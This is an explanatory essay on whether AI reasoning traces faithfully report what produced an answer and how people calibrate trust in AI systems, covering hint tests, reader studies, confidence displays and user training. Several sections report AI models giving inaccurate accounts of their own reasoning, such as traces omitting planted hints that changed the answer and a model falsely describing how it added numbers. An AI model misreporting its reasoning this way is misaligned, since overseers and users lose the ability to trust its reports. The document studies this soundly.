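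A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. Whether readers interpret it correctly is a separate question. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its trace mentions only her income and debts. The trace is unfaithful, and even a careful reader could not learn from it that the postcode mattered. Another model's trace might include the sentence that determined the answer, but a reader might skip it as filler. Researchers could find the first problem by testing the model, but they would have to test readers to find the second.

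### The hint test

A tester usually can't see what produced an answer, so she adds something that may change it and then looks for that thing in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
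3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced it. If the model stays with B or moves to D, set the case aside.
4. Check whether the trace for the second answer acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by the hint whose traces acknowledge it. The test detects only one kind of omission, so a trace that mentions the professor may still misdescribe everything else that went into the answer.

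Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, before reasoning models existed. By Young's account, they planted cues such as an expert's suggested answer, and models followed cues that their written reasoning never mentioned. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

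Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, the newest from early 2026. Five of the hints were added text, and these moved the answer to the hinted option in about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

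Young also scored the same traces a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This gave 83% overall, and the two methods disagreed about which hints the traces leave out:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes it | 54% | 97% |
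| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects it | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79% | 88% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The phrase search counted any reference to what the professor believes, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. If a model mentioned the professor's view, said it would check independently, and then argued for C, the search would count the hint as acknowledged, but the judge might not. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the scoring rule. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with Young's Claude judge, against 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

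Chance can also distort the rates. Because a model's answers vary between runs, *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model changes its answer 9% of the time without a hint, and picks each of the other three options equally often. Then 3% of hinted runs would move to the hinted option by chance, and a faithful trace of those runs would not credit the hint. The "you chose this before" hint, which had the lowest rate from the Claude judge, moved only 11% of runs, so chance would account for more than a quarter of its cases. Young used settings meant to make the output repeatable, which reduces the problem. Running each unhinted question several times would measure how much variation remains.

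Whether a trace mentions a hint may depend on whether the hint was helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who checks traces only for harmful influences could wrongly conclude that the traces are nearly complete.

None of these 2026 rates comes from the closed models that most people use. The test may also become less useful as models improve, because testers can't score a model when it ignores the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

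### Which sentence mattered?

Even a complete trace helps only readers who can tell which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on school maths problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always solved. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a specific later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted sentence.

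Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a trace up to a target sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences would change the target sentence if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Experience with AI made no detectable difference, and neither did spending longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

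One of the questions shows what went wrong. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started to plan what to find first. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, because it contains the 60, but the model can still get that number from the problem itself when the sentence is removed.

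Readers look for the sentence that supplies the information, as they would in a person's argument, while the test measures which sentence influences the next one. The instructions explained the task in terms of deletion, so participants weren't simply answering a different question. Still, the result only concerns how sentences in the trace influence later ones. It doesn't show that a sum worked out in a trace has no effect on the final answer, and on problems this easy the models may not have needed a trace at all.

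### Do traces make people too trusting?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
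|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In the table, people shown a trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the claim in the study's abstract that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, which Kambhampati and colleagues repeat in their case against calling traces "thinking". Each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so small differences mean little. Accepting 54% of wrong answers is a problem even if traces don't increase the rate.

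Participants said that 57% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Yet another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they played no part in producing the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people likewise found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than raw R1 traces. A text can give readers a strong sense of how a model reached its answer because it was written for readers.

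### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Readers could misjudge every link between sentences in a model's reasoning and still learn something useful from its stated reasons. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test for this called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether people can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to changed versions of the question. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believes this explanation will expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

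To test whether a model's explanations predict its answers, researchers collected changed questions to which each explanation implies an answer. An explanation's precision is the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's explanations scored 81% when it wrote them before answering and 84% when it wrote them afterwards, so reasoning first did not make them a better guide to its answers. Different people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was correlated with each other at 0.39 but with precision at only about 0.02, so readers can't use plausibility to pick out the reliable explanations.

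The 80% lacks a baseline, because someone who knows about Casablanca could often guess GPT-4's answer without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues supplied one by having predictors guess with and without the explanation, then measuring the share of errors it removed:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion held when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain information an outsider couldn't work out.

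Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This is the best evidence that stated reasons carry information about current models. But the predictors were language models, which gained far more from explanations than people did in Hong and Roth's study. The text may contain the information in a form that people don't pick up.

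### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling traces "thinking" or "reasoning". They think nobody should assume that the text in a trace leads logically to the model's answer. They set aside whether models reason as people do, which they consider hard to determine.

Their main evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example paired a maze with its solution and a log of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. A trained model wrote a similar log before giving a path, and a program could check every line of it. The validity of the log was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path. The team then trained models with each maze's log swapped for one from a different maze. These models solved mazes as well as before, or better. Performance dipped only when the training data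 mixed correct and swapped logs, so a consistent pattern may have mattered more than what the logs meant.

They also question whether a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on grids with no walls, where the path is trivial, and often wrote a very long trace before failing.

Kambhampati's group got similar results from language models, which are very different from models trained only on mazes. Llama and Qwen models did better at answering questions after training on wrong traces with right answers than after training on correct traces. These experiments show that intermediate text can help a model without making sense. Whether a particular trace works this way needs to be tested.

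Part of the argument goes too far. DeepSeek presented "aha" in R1's traces as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state that the word could describe, and that the only change afterwards is one more token of text. But something in the model's activations made "aha" the likely next word, and researchers have found intermediate results of calculations in activations. Whether the word marks such a result is an open empirical question, though Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word alone is not evidence of one.

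They advise basing trust on checks of the answer itself. That works for a path through a maze or a piece of code. It helps less when someone asks which of two job offers to take, because she has no known correct answer to compare it with.

### When the model needs its trace

The argument for trusting traces more is that a model can complete only so many dependent steps before it has to write something down, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Claude Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything. In a calculation with hundreds of steps, the later ones need earlier results. Unless the model has a shortcut, it has to write those results down and read them back, which makes the trace part of how it gets its answer. Tomek Korbak and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to defend reading traces as a safety check.

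If they are right, hint tests are a poor measure of how faithful traces are on hard problems. A model needs no written working to follow a professor's suggestion, so it can do so whatever the trace contains. The maths problems in Levy and colleagues' experiment were also easy for the models. These results may therefore apply less to a user who relies on a trace of a long tax calculation than to one who wants to know why a chatbot recommended a hotel.

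A tester can check whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied considerably by task. In the tax example, the tester could change one subtotal halfway through and let the model continue. If the final figure changes by the corresponding amount, the model used the subtotal. If it stays the same, the model either corrected the error or wasn't relying on that line.

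The argument has two weak points. A task that needs a written trace today may not need one next year, if a better model can do more of it within its layers. And a model may need the text without using the meaning a reader finds in it, as the swapped maze logs show. Changing the subtotal tests directly whether the model uses that meaning, because only a model that calculates with the subtotal will change the total to match.

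### People misreport their reasons too

People who defend words like "reasoning" for machines often reply that humans also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. The classic evidence is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

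This is close to a hint test on people. The shoppers had minds and still gave false accounts of their reasons, so a low faithfulness rate, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%, can't prove that a model doesn't reason.

However, the comparison with human reports is no reason to believe the trace. If human reports are also unreliable, the sensible response is to check both. The comparison also doesn't show that the two errors have the same source. In *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense*, Jessica Hullman (2026) objects that people who use this defence start from a surface resemblance between what people and machines report, then treat the two as equivalent without a solid reason to think that similar processes produce them.

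She adds that we have words like "reasoning" and "belief" partly because we can feel the difference between really thinking and going through the motions. She argues that applying these words to machines separates them from the experience that gave them their meaning, though she says in the comments on her post that she isn't asking people to stop using them. This second objection is about what the words mean, so someone could accept it and still find that a trace predicts a model's next answer very well.

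The shoppers also explained themselves after choosing, whereas a model writes its trace before answering and then works from it. The trace is closer to the scratch work a student writes during an exam. The shoppers' explanations are more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, which it gave after it had already added 36 and 59. Evidence against one kind of text doesn't automatically count against the other. Researchers can also delete a line from a model's trace and run the model again, which they can't do with a person.

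### Using a trace without over-reading it

- Find out whether the product shows the trace or a summary. A summary may leave out the line that mattered.
- Ask whether the model needed the trace. If it gives the same answer with reasoning turned off, the trace may have contributed little.
- Don't treat silence as evidence. If the trace never mentions the applicant's postcode, change the postcode and run the case again, several times with each version.
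- For a long calculation, alter an intermediate result and see whether the answer follows.
- Test a stated principle on a slightly different case.
- Give no weight to "hmm", "aha" or the length of the text.
- Check the answer by a route that doesn't go through the trace, such as a source, a calculator or someone who knows the subject.

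## Adjusting the system and its users to each other

A tester who has found where people's expectations go wrong can change what the system displays, how it presents itself, what its users learn or how it behaves. Any of these changes can seem to work when it hasn't, because people may like it or feel better informed without predicting the system any better.

### Showing how confident the model is

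A language model often contains information about its own reliability that its users never see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach them. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

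The researchers then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
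| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These models are old, and the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a current model on everyday questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident but not better judges. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was.

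In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and people's estimates followed the wording. The researchers then looked only at the responses in which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For these, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates reliable wording, since no participant used a system whose wording was reliable throughout. With such a system, people might learn to rely on the wording more, or they might stop noticing it.

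Even in the simulation, people's own answers did not become more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to give. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a colleague.

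Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanation. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might not be moving in the same direction. Freire and colleagues suggest expressing the doubt in a banner coded into the interface instead, which would keep it separate from the explanation. They also caution that what a model says about its confidence is not a calibrated estimate, so the designer has to get an estimate from another source and check it against outcomes.

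If a signal lowers people's confidence by the same amount on right and wrong answers, it has failed, because it has made them warier but no better at choosing which answers to check.

### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

Suppose a doctor decides which patients to treat, and a classifier gives each patient a calibrated score for the chance of benefiting. She also has evidence the classifier lacks, such as how the patient looked in the consulting room, and she forms her own low, medium or high confidence that the treatment will help.

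*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a rational doctor may be unable to make the best decisions with such a score. "Rational" here means that if she treats one patient, she also treats any patient for whom her own confidence and the score are both at least as high.

The table illustrates a pattern from their proof using chances of 20% and 80%. Each percentage is the share of patients in a group of 100 who benefit.

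| Doctor's own confidence | Score 40% | Score 50% | Score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Middling | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The share of patients who benefit in each column matches its score, so the score is calibrated. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 20%, 50% and 60% of the patients in the three rows benefit. If needless treatment is as bad as missed treatment, the best policy is to treat the three groups in which 80% of patients benefit, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But at a score of 50%, that policy treats the patients she is moderately confident about and turns away those she is confident about, which no sensible doctor would do. Her best consistent policy is to treat both of those groups and everyone else she is confident about, which is right for 420 patients. Using only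 the score, or only her judgment, would be right for 360.

The condition that removes the problem is called human alignment. Write *Y* = 1 if the patient benefits, *h* for the doctor's confidence and *b* for the score. Then

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

When both signals go up, the true chance must not go down. The largest violation in the table is 60 points, between the two groups with a score of 50%.

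The designer can fix this by calibrating the score separately within each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. For patients she is confident about, scores of 40%, 50% and 80% become 80%, 20% and 80%. For those she is moderately confident about, 40% and 50% become 20% and 80%. She can then treat everyone who scores above 50% and make the right decision for 480 patients. However, she has to record her confidence before she sees the score, and the designer needs enough known outcomes at each level. A colleague who means something different by "high" confidence would need a separate calibration.

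The evidence from people is weaker than the theorem. In existing data on four tasks, people helped by the AI beat the AI alone only on the task with the least misalignment. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advise caution about this result. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw an AI's calibrated confidence and could then change their guess. By biasing which cards players saw, the researchers varied how well players' own confidence aligned with the AI's. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess.

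But those groups had also seen different cards. A fourth group gives a cleaner test because it saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, and only the AI's confidence differed, which the researchers had recalibrated with data from 302 other players. The largest violation fell from 20 points to 12, and players ended on the best guess about 2 points more often. That is a small gain for the extra data, though the researchers expect more from a finer recalibration. A designer who tries this should check new data for pairs of confidence levels that are still in the wrong order.

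### Learning to read a bad score

A designer could leave people to learn what an AI's confidence score means instead of repairing the score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each in which to learn this. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

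| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. When the scale was reversed, 44% of participants still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

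The researchers describe what people learned with an equation in which *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the chance a person gives the AI of being right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the score. When the displayed score is 50%, the last term is zero, so only *b* matters. Participants started with *b* at about 0.6, so they read 50% as 65%. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 for those with the overconfident AI, and they read 50% as 13%.

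This suggests that a consistently inflated score does little lasting harm if people find out immediately whether each answer was right. But the experiment made learning easy, because feedback came after every trial and someone who interpreted the score perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about her taxes, by contrast, may learn of a mistake a year later or never.

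What users learn also goes out of date when the system changes. If the developer repairs the overconfident score so that 50% means 50%, a user who has learned to read 50% as 13% will reject answers she should consider. The developer should announce such a change and give users some answers to practise on.

### Removing human-like cues

Many proposals for reducing over-attribution would make a chatbot seem less like a person. Freire and colleagues describe three ideas from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Users could get a short briefing before they start, or regular prompts to change the chatbot's personality settings, as players do with video game characters. The chatbot could also break character occasionally to remind users what it is. Freire and colleagues note that these measures still need testing where people would use them. Labels alone may do little, because people can treat a computer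 like a person even when they know it is a machine.

For *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected ways to make a system's output less human-like, partly by having people edit samples. In *HumT DumT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky used a language model's probabilities to score how human-like a text's tone is. They applied the score to records of which replies people preferred and found that users preferred less human-like replies in many contexts. They also presented a method that lowers the score while preserving the model's performance. Human-like tone was associated with warmth and social closeness, so users would probably lose these if the tone became less human-like. Someone who talks to a companion app every night would probably miss them, though someone who wants a recipe may not.

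Some human-like wording helps people judge an answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictitious AI search engine. When the answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were more accurate. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. A designer who deletes "I" everywhere may remove a useful warning. It is safer to remove one cue at a time and measure the effect.

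Preferences and ratings of human-likeness can't show whether making a chatbot plainer has worked. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" label made people hand tasks over entirely to the AI less often, but it also lowered their opinion of the AI in general. If users of a plainer chatbot accept as many wrong answers as before, or reject more right ones, the redesign has changed how they see the chatbot without making them better at judging its answers.

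### Mechanistic words and mental words

Manuals, warnings and news stories could also drop words like "knows" and "understands". The argument is that one such word leads readers to assume other mental abilities. A reader who accepts that an assistant "understands" her lease may also assume that it remembers last week's conversation and would mention a problem she hadn't asked about. Freire and colleagues point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker.

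The argument against mechanistic descriptions is that they often don't help users predict anything they care about. "It computes a probability for each next token" applies equally to the model's right and wrong answers. Users can do more with "It thinks your sister lives in Leeds, because you wrote that earlier", which helps them predict which restaurants it will suggest and shows them how to correct it. This is Dennett's defence of the intentional stance, applied to instructions for users. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a short video explaining the mechanism also failed to lower people's ratings of AI systems' mental capacities.

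Mental words are easier to justify when the aim is to help users predict what a system will do, provided that the description states each word's limits. "The assistant understands your lease" leads users to expect too much, and "the assistant processes tokens" doesn't help them. A better description would be "The assistant can find clauses in the lease you upload, but it hasn't seen the emails in which your landlord agreed to change them." Freire and colleagues also call for descriptions of specific capacities. To choose between two wordings, a designer can show each to half of a group of new users and ask them all to predict the same twenty answers from the assistant.

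### Training the users

A user may misjudge a system because she misjudges her own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own performance on logic questions relied too little on an AI's advice. The experiment tested two remedies. One was a tutorial that showed participants the correct answers to questions they had got wrong and explained why their own choices were wrong. The other was an explanation of the AI's advice, based on the logical parts of the text.

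The tutorial made people much more accurate at judging their own ability, and the explanations did not. But across all participants, the gains in appropriate reliance and performance were small enough to be due to chance. People who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, while people who had underestimated themselves got worse at this. The researchers suspect that learning how good they were made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. Trainers should therefore test people first and give the tutorial to those who overestimate themselves.

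That tutorial was about people's own ability. To correct projection, people need practice on tasks that are easy for humans but hard for the machine, or the reverse. A brief session by Chiang and colleagues comes closer to this. They told people that a model might perform differently on different data, and people then relied on it less for data unlike its training data. The session didn't teach people where to expect more of the model, which those who project also need to learn.

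A fuller version could use the ask, show and ask again procedure as a lesson. The learner predicts the system's success on one task that looks easy and one that looks hard, then sees both results. After a few dozen pairs, she is shown her average error for each type. The examples have to include successes on hard tasks as well as silly failures, or the lesson will teach general distrust. In the drone study by de Visser and colleagues, news of one faulty aid lowered trust in three perfect ones. The trainer can check for general distrust by including a type of task on which the learner's predictions were already accurate. If those predictions get worse, she has applied the lesson too broadly.

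### Teaching people the machine's concepts

AI systems sometimes learn patterns that people have no concept for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with its choice of one line of play over another. They kept patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles of the same kinds. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new puzzles than in the first set.

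A solution counted as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, so the study also tested how well people could predict a machine. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts, because it had only four players and no group that practised without seeing the solutions. There is also little reason to expect a similar gain for ordinary chatbot users. Grandmasters can learn an unfamiliar plan from a few positions because they already know thousands of familiar ones.

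John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should share new words for such concepts. People read an existing word with its human meaning, as they do when a feature is labelled "regret". In their demonstrations, the researchers taught a language model one new word for a longer reply and another for more varied replies, and could then use the words in requests. Both words describe something people already wanted from the model. Teaching people a word for something only the model has found would be harder. Users have learned nothing from a new word if they replace it with the nearest familiar one and make the same predictions as before.

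### When each side builds a picture of the other

Also in 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which the model actively helps users understand it. Over a long conversation, the model infers what the user believes and adapts its explanations accordingly, while the user comes to understand the model better. A good tutor similarly adapts an explanation after noticing that a pupil always forgets to carry when adding.

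The method depends on the model describing itself accurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was apparently false, and a model that also had information about its user's habits could teach her such an explanation very effectively. The proposal acknowledges that the method gives up completeness, is poorly suited to high-stakes cases with possibly deceptive models, and is hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation. One way around the evaluation problem is to test her afterwards on answers the model gives in fresh conversations, where it has no information about her.

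Other proposals have both the system and its users change. *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2024) defines mutual learning as a process in which people and AI "preserve, exchange, and improve knowledge" as they work together. Designers would draw out what experts know, build it into a model, extract what the model learns from data, and put that into a form people can use. In one example, the builders of a network for predicting low blood pressure during surgery based its structure on how an anaesthesiologist organises the problem, then trained it on data from operations. That should make the network easier for a doctor to follow, though it may also build in the anaesthesiologist's mistakes. Wang and Chen report no experiment on whether mutual learning improves people's expectations of AI.

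de Visser and colleagues distinguish two ways in which trust can change in a team of people and machines. In passive calibration, each side updates its estimate of the other from what happens. In active calibration, one side deliberately tries to influence the other's trust, for example by lowering expectations that are too high or repairing trust after a failure. Their model allows for attempts that hamper calibration as well as attempts that help.

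A system that adjusts to its user also needs a good measure of what the user believes. In another of their studies, people asked a chatbot about moral problems, and it appeared either as a human-like robot or on a web page. They rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it. Software would have aimed to lower their trust if it adapted to the ratings, but might have aimed to raise it if it adapted to the intentions. Users' predictions of what the system will get right are a better target, because software can compare them with outcomes.

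### Making the system behave as people expect

The remaining option is to change the system so that people's existing expectations of it are correct. If a model failed only where a person with its other abilities would fail, projection would give accurate predictions. Developers can get closer to this by removing failures on tasks that people find easy, such as the single-variable calculus in Vafa and colleagues' example. Making the model worse at hard tasks would also make projection more accurate, but the model would be less useful to its users.

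When people see that a system resembles them in one way, they may assume it resembles them in other ways that it doesn't. In a study of graduate admissions described by Wang and Chen, users most valued seeing which variables a model weighed, partly because this told them whether the model might judge as they did, which they used to decide whether to trust it. But a model can weigh the same variables as an admissions officer and still treat an unusual application in a way that no officer would.

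An assistant can make fewer mistakes and still do more harm if its user becomes less careful. In an invented example, an assistant makes ten mistakes in every hundred answers, and some are so odd that its user stays alert and catches five of the ten. The developer then removes four of the oddest mistakes and makes the assistant's manner more natural. The user relaxes and catches only one mistake in ten, so on average 5.4 of the remaining six get through, up from five.

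Developers should therefore fix the easy failures without making the system sound more human at the same time, or at least test the two changes separately. The warning sign is that people cut back on checking the system by more than its drop in errors justifies.

### A protocol for one deployment

A hypothetical housing charity has 40 advisers who use a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. The manager suspects that the advisers trust the chatbot to look up simple rules but distrust it with long documents.

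1. **Write down the belief and the decision it affects.** Here the advisers seem to believe that the chatbot finds hard what they find hard, which determines which answers they check.
2. **Test the chatbot.** Collect recent questions of both types with answers that a specialist has verified. Run each several times with the settings the advisers use, and record the version.
3. **Measure the advisers.** Have them estimate the chatbot's chance of success on each question before they see its answer. On a separate set, show them the answers and record which ones they accept. Include extra wrong answers in this set, because a chatbot that is right 80% of the time gets only 12 of 60 questions wrong.
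4. **Pick one change that fits the error.** Errors that differ by type of task call for practice with feedback on each type. If the advisers can't tell good answers from bad ones within a type, a confidence signal or source links are a better choice.
5. **Give the change to half of the advisers, chosen at random.** Let the others spend the same time using the chatbot as usual. Decide in advance what result would count as success and what would end the trial.
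6. **Measure both halves again with new questions.** Record the time they take and how useful they find the chatbot, since these are the likeliest costs.

The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success on rules (actual 78%) | 92% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Expected success on long documents (actual 82%) | 55% | 72% | 56% | 60% |
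| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 43% | 61% | 58% |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 85% | 83% | 84% |

The trained advisers' error on rules shrank from 14 points to 3, and on long documents from 27 points to 10. The untrained advisers also improved a little on long documents just by using the chatbot, so the training doesn't account for all of that gain. The last two rows show that the trained advisers became more selective. If their acceptance of right answers had also dropped by 17 points, the training would have made them more suspicious of every answer, and the manager would have needed to withdraw it.

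She should repeat the advisers' test after a couple of months, when they may have forgotten some of the lesson, and repeat both tests whenever the supplier updates the chatbot.
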